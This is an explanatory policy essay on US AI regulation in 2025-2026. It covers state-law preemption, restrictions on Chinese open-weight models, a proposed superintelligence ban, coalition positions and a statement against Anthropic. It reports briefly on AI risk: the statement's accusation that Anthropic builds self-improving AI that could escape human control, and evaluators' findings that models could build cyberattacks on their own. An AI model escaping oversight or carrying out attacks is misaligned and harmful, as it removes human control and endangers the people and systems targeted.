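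In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other organizations asked Democrats in Congress to disavow endorsements from Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz helped finance. The 13 worked on children's safety, disability rights, oversight of technology companies and AI safety, so safety groups had joined the progressives. Some people who had agreed about openness were now on opposite sides, since a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement alongside Kak.

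### State laws or one federal law

Leading the Future supports preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had proposed such a moratorium a year earlier, testified for it at a House hearing that month. So did Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture firm that has invested in Mistral. They warned that dozens of differing state laws would be hardest on start-ups. Kak testified against the moratorium because Congress had passed almost nothing to replace the state laws it would suspend.

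On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the agreement, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had fought to keep a version of the moratorium, voted to remove it after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn fell apart. In December, President Trump tried another route, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

The next serious attempt in Congress to preempt state laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes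 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected at once. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The investors' argument is much the same as the one about fixed costs. A start-up with one lawyer has to read as many state laws as Google does. This argument is weaker for frontier rules such as SB 53, which largely exempt small companies, than for laws on hiring or chatbots that apply to every company selling the product.

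Open developers have a further reason to want one rule for all states. A closed developer could refuse customers in a state whose law it couldn't comply with, but nobody can keep a downloadable file out of a single state. The strictest state's law could therefore determine what an open developer publishes anywhere.

Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to regulate model development and let states punish harmful uses. This division can be hard to apply. If a state forbids chatbots from encouraging children to hurt themselves, a developer may have to train its model differently to comply, so the law concerns both use and development. The Tech Oversight Project warns that federal preemption would wipe out state laws protecting children and workers and banning surveillance pricing. Whether it would do so depends on how Congress defines development.

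Progressives and ethics critics defend state authority for slightly different reasons. Progressives value state attorneys general because they bring their own antitrust cases, including against Google, and can act even when a company has won over a federal regulator. The critics care more about state rules on face recognition, hiring and children, for which Congress has passed few equivalents. It isn't clear that the nonprofits in the open-weights camp, such as Mozilla and EleutherAI, share the investors' enthusiasm for preemption.

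### Conservatives who dislike big tech

Conservatives helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, opposed it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Hawley and Bannon had also praised Khan's work at the FTC. But conservatives who agree with antitrust progressives about monopoly don't always agree with them about regulation.

Ferguson shows the difference most clearly. As chair of the FTC, he took the agency's monopoly case against Meta to trial, but he distrusts both new safety rules and the antitrust exemption. He wants competition to discipline the companies, so he sees a weaker regulator as a benefit, whereas Khan wants Congress to legislate. Trump's December order also gave the FTC a role in preemption by telling it to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models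 to alter truthful answers.

Hawley accepts a larger role for government. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. The bill is closer to what Khlaaf wants than to anything Ferguson has proposed. A progressive who needs Republican votes against an exemption can probably find them in both Hawley's camp and Ferguson's, but only Hawley's is likely to help pass a testing law.

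### Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3's success in July 2026 revived proposed restrictions that the Trump administration had already rejected. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several from 2025.

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American users who lacked a license.
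- It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its power to protect supply chains.
- Security agencies considered publishing a warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these ideas, but some of those officials had since left. The last idea would have favored the largest cloud providers even without a ban, since few small hosts could afford to guarantee anyone's security.

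Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists further ideas from that July, including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, disclosure rules and summonses to hostile hearings. The article itself proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from, and barring those that fail from the American market. It points out that China already makes foreign developers submit models for approval, though its officials check them for political content.

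A new group, the Little Tech Association, made the start-ups' appeal that month, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The administration was sympathetic to open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration's comments as an attempt to protect open development while being tough on China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's voluntary framework, published in August, left out open models. In September, a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

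The evidence of danger changed quickly. On July 23, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than other frontier models. By September, an American developer was reporting that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks without help, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites that finding in its November 20 joint report with the House's select committee on China.

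The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun investigating in April. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They concluded that the US had no open-weight alternative that was competitive on both price and performance.

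The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion to replace. Models are easier to remove in one respect, as the developers who moved on from Llama showed. But a company can adapt and rename a model until its customers no longer know where it came from, which makes it harder to remove.

The chairmen's commercial warning about Chinese developers resembles Khan's about American companies. They write that the developers are losing money to win users, that new licenses make some large companies negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

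They also describe attacks on South Korean banks this fall in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These attacks are better evidence of real misuse than the 2025 prototype ransomware. But a rule against American companies using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who had no reason to obey it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require a list of the AI components in a product, and set up an American open-weight program. Most open-weights advocates could support the American program. The restrictions are narrower than the general ban start-ups feared, though suppliers with federal contracts might drop Chinese models in all their work to be safe.

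Antitrust progressives disagree about open weights. Khan encouraged them, but Elizabeth Warren seems to have supported restricting them. She was one of five Democratic senators who wrote to the commerce secretary in July 2025 to oppose selling Nvidia's chips to China. Axios (2025) reported that the senators also objected to the administration's support for American open-weight models, because they saw restricting such models as another way to slow China down. Open weights were probably a secondary concern, since a press release about the letter from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner discusses only chips. Still, Warren has called for strict limits on the power of big technology companies, and restricting open weights would have removed a source of competition for them.

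Among the ethics critics, Venkatasubramanian worried about what researchers would lose. AI Now has long complained that companies use talk of a race with China to escape regulation. This complaint suggests that AI Now would prefer rules based on what a model does to rules based on which country it comes from, but it isn't a position on a ban.

### A ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, people who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death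 penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, includes in its definition of superintelligence any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could overthrow the government. Many people would say that the best models of 2026 already meet the first test, so an official who read it literally might ban products now on sale.

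The wording on modification would be hardest on open developers, who would have to guarantee that nobody could easily turn their models into banned ones. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be impossible if its weights were already public.

Sanders speaks of "AI oligarchs", and many antitrust progressives would share his suspicion of them and his preference for law over a private agreement. A legal pause would need no antitrust waiver. But it could protect the leaders, who would go on selling their existing models while no challenger could train a better one. A progressive might therefore want the pause to include price rules or a duty to serve competitors, and the sponsors' announcement includes neither.

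The bill's announcement names no endorsers, and which organizations in the three groups support it is not established. Bender and Hanna had criticized Sanders's panel on extinction in May. But the bill's agency would also remove dangerous capabilities, and Khlaaf wants developers to stop building hacking abilities. The clearest opposition came from outside the three groups. Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical advances and lower prices (ITIF 2026).

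### Positions by proposal

| Proposal | Antitrust progressives | Open-weights advocates | AI ethics critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety rules | For: Khan wants Congress to legislate, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 | Divided: Ramaswamy and Perault would regulate harmful use only, while OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act | For, if independent: Khlaaf wants auditors whom companies can't choose |
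| Limits on publishing weights | Divided: Khan encouraged open weights, while Axios reports that Warren joined senators who wanted limits | Against: Xinhua reports that the July letter's signers opposed early restrictions | Divided: Kak signed the statement by Mozilla, while Khlaaf wants no developer to build hacking abilities |
| Antitrust exemption | Against: Hanley and Rao call it a ruse | Divided: Huang opposed slowing down, while OpenAI backed Amodei's essay | Skeptical: Karpf doubts that the companies should set the pace |
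| Preemption | Against: The Tech Oversight Project defends state laws | For among investors such as Andreessen Horowitz; not established for Mozilla | Against: Kak testified against the 2025 moratorium |
| Cutting off Chinese models | Not established: Warren's letter, as Axios describes it, concerned chips and American models | Against: HSToday reports that almost 200 companies objected | Mostly not established; Venkatasubramanian told Axios that researchers would suffer |
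| Ban on superintelligence | Not established: the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders named no endorsers | Not established, though Huang opposes slowing down in general | Not established, though Bender and Hanna criticized Sanders's earlier panel |
| Public computing for researchers and start-ups | For: the Open Markets Institute and Narechania and Sitaraman | For: Ramaswamy and Perault | Skeptical: West objects to public support for the industry |

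Public computing is the one proposal that both antitrust progressives and investors in start-ups clearly want. Taxpayers would pay for it, so it would cost neither group anything. If the program bought its own machines instead of renting them from the large cloud companies, it might also answer some of the ethics critics' objections. On safety rules, the progressives and the ethics critics are closer to each other than either is to the investors. The exemption has opponents in every group, which helps explain why it met so much resistance so quickly.

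### An alliance against one company

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Anthropic began selling shares to the public the next day and raised more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted over 1,000 signers within a week.

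The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly calls the signers a "rare coalition". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Joseph Jacks, who invests in open-source companies, signed from the open-weights side. Other signers included Rumman Chowdhury, who studies how to audit algorithms, Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru against the ideology of leading AI developers, and safety researchers such as Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and David Krueger. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also mentions Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop much faster. The initial list included Lawrence Lessig but no antitrust group.

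The signers could agree partly because they didn't say which regulation was self-serving. Safety advocates had attacked Anthropic's October draft for being too weak, while many open-weights advocates thought Anthropic's earlier proposals asked for too much. The statement proposes no law, so nobody had to choose between those complaints. It also concerns only Anthropic, and a customer who left because of it might go to OpenAI.

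In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim thinks people worried about extinction may need popular anger at AI companies to get anything passed, but that this will work only if they can build a lasting coalition that also cares about present harms. He found the basis for such a coalition weak. The Tech Oversight Project's letter in April was a small example of such cooperation, and the joint sponsorship of SB 1047 was a larger one. Wolf's signature is harder to turn into further cooperation, because Hugging Face and the Center for AI Safety disagreed over SB 1047 and a similar bill would probably divide them again.
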